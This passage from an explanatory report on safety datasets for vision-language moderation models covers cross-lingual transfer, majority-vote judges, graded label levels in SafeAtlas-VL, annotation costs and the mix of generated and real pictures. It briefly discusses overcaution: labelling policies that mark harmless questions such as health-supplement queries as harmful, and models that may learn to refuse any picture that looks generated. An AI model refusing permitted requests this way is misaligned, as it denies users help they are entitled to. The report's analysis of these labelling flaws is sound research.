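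Safety training may carry over easily to new languages because these models had already learned the languages, and some refusals in them, before the training began. Results from a moderation model fit that explanation. Singh, Doshi and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator*, trained Gemma 3 4B on safety data in 12 languages that did not include Vietnamese or Russian. On a multilingual benchmark where 1 is perfect, the trained model scored 0.719 in Vietnamese and 0.722 in Russian, slightly above its 0.713 in English. Without this training, Gemma had already scored 0.676 in Vietnamese and 0.689 in Russian, so most of the ability came from the original model.

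### Who decides what is harmful

The assumption that labels are correct is hard to check because most labels now come from other models. In the review of VLGuard's labels described earlier, the researcher disagreed with both kinds of label, and also considered 11 of the 50 samples labeled safe to be harmful. A harmful picture labeled safe is paired with an ordinary answer, which teaches the model to respond. That answer may still be acceptable if the question is innocent.

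Using several judges should reduce such errors, and ContraSafe-VL takes the majority vote of three models. If each judge is wrong with probability $e$ and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability

$$3e^2(1-e) + e^3$$

If three judges each err independently with probability $e = 0.1$, their majority vote is wrong 2.8% of the time, compared with 10% for a single judge. The improvement shrinks if the judges make the same mistakes, such as all overlooking the same danger, and this is likely when they learned from similar data.

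Wang and colleagues used disagreement among three moderation models to grade the safety of requests and responses in SafeAtlas-VL. One model has three possible verdicts and the other two have two each, which makes 12 combinations. They sorted these into five levels, from "safe core" to "unsafe core", based on how often examples with each combination were labeled unsafe in SPA-VL and BeaverTails-V. The two extreme levels require all three models to agree.

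Under that rule, a request that is dangerous only because of its picture can reach the highest level only if Qwen3Guard, a judge that processes only text, raises a false alarm. Qwen3Guard should rate the question about running at the edge of a cliff as safe, for example. The labels may therefore understate danger in the cases where a model needs the picture to recognize it.

Reviewers who audited 4,500 items in SafeAtlas-VL found 94.3% of them correct. In a separate study, five people assigned levels to 600 items, and their most common choice matched the dataset's level only 52.5% of the time, although it was within one level for 83.8% of items. Reviewers may accept a label they would not have chosen themselves, so an audit can make labels look more certain than they are.

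Wang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on these labels, and it matched the human choices 59.8% of the time, more often than the labels did. With enough examples, training can average out scattered errors but not consistent ones. If a labelling policy treats every question about a health supplement as harmful, a model trained on a larger dataset will only learn that policy more thoroughly.

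### Pictures that are hard to collect

Harmful pictures are harder to collect and share than harmful text. Singh and colleagues note that pictures may show real people or copyrighted works, some content is legally restricted, and annotators need protection from disturbing material. Trained reviewers are also expensive. In their project, one person labelled each item, a second check followed, and an audit covered a random 10%.

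The annotation method also affects which pictures end up in the data. Singh and colleagues gave annotators a generated request and a caption and asked them to find a matching photograph. This was 25% to 30% slower than supplying photographs and asking for matching requests, because annotators often couldn't find a suitable photograph. The faster method is the natural choice, but it limits the dataset to dangers for which someone already has a usable photograph.

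Image generators can fill some of those gaps. Many dangerous scenes are rare on the web, so Wang and colleagues included 26.8 million pictures from seven image generators in their initial pool of 238 million. They used several generators so that no single visual style would dominate. But generated pictures can create a new shortcut. If developers generate mostly harmful scenes and take most harmless ones from photographs, a model could learn to refuse pictures that look generated. Counting how many generated pictures and photographs have each label would reveal the imbalance, just as counting opening words did for VLGuard.

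Singh and colleagues avoided most of this risk by using real photographs or text on a plain background for 99% of the training pictures in their human-labelled set. They criticise VLGuard for relying heavily on synthetic images that are often blurry, but most of the collections VLGuard drew on don't fit that description. The 500 pictures from Hateful Memes are artificial in that researchers composed them, but they make up only a quarter of the training set.

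Datasets of real photographs also have gaps. Singh and colleagues took their photographs from a few approved sources and warn that some regions, groups of people and everyday settings may be overrepresented. Wang and colleagues excluded pictures that their filters flagged as showing minors or identifiable faces. This protects the people pictured but removes much of the material a model would need to learn about privacy, harassment and child safety.

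Users will still send pictures of children. A parent may ask about a photograph of a toddler beside a swimming pool, and a model trained on the filtered data would have to apply what it learned from pictures of adults. The SafeAtlas-VL test set went through the same filters, so it would not show whether the model can do this.
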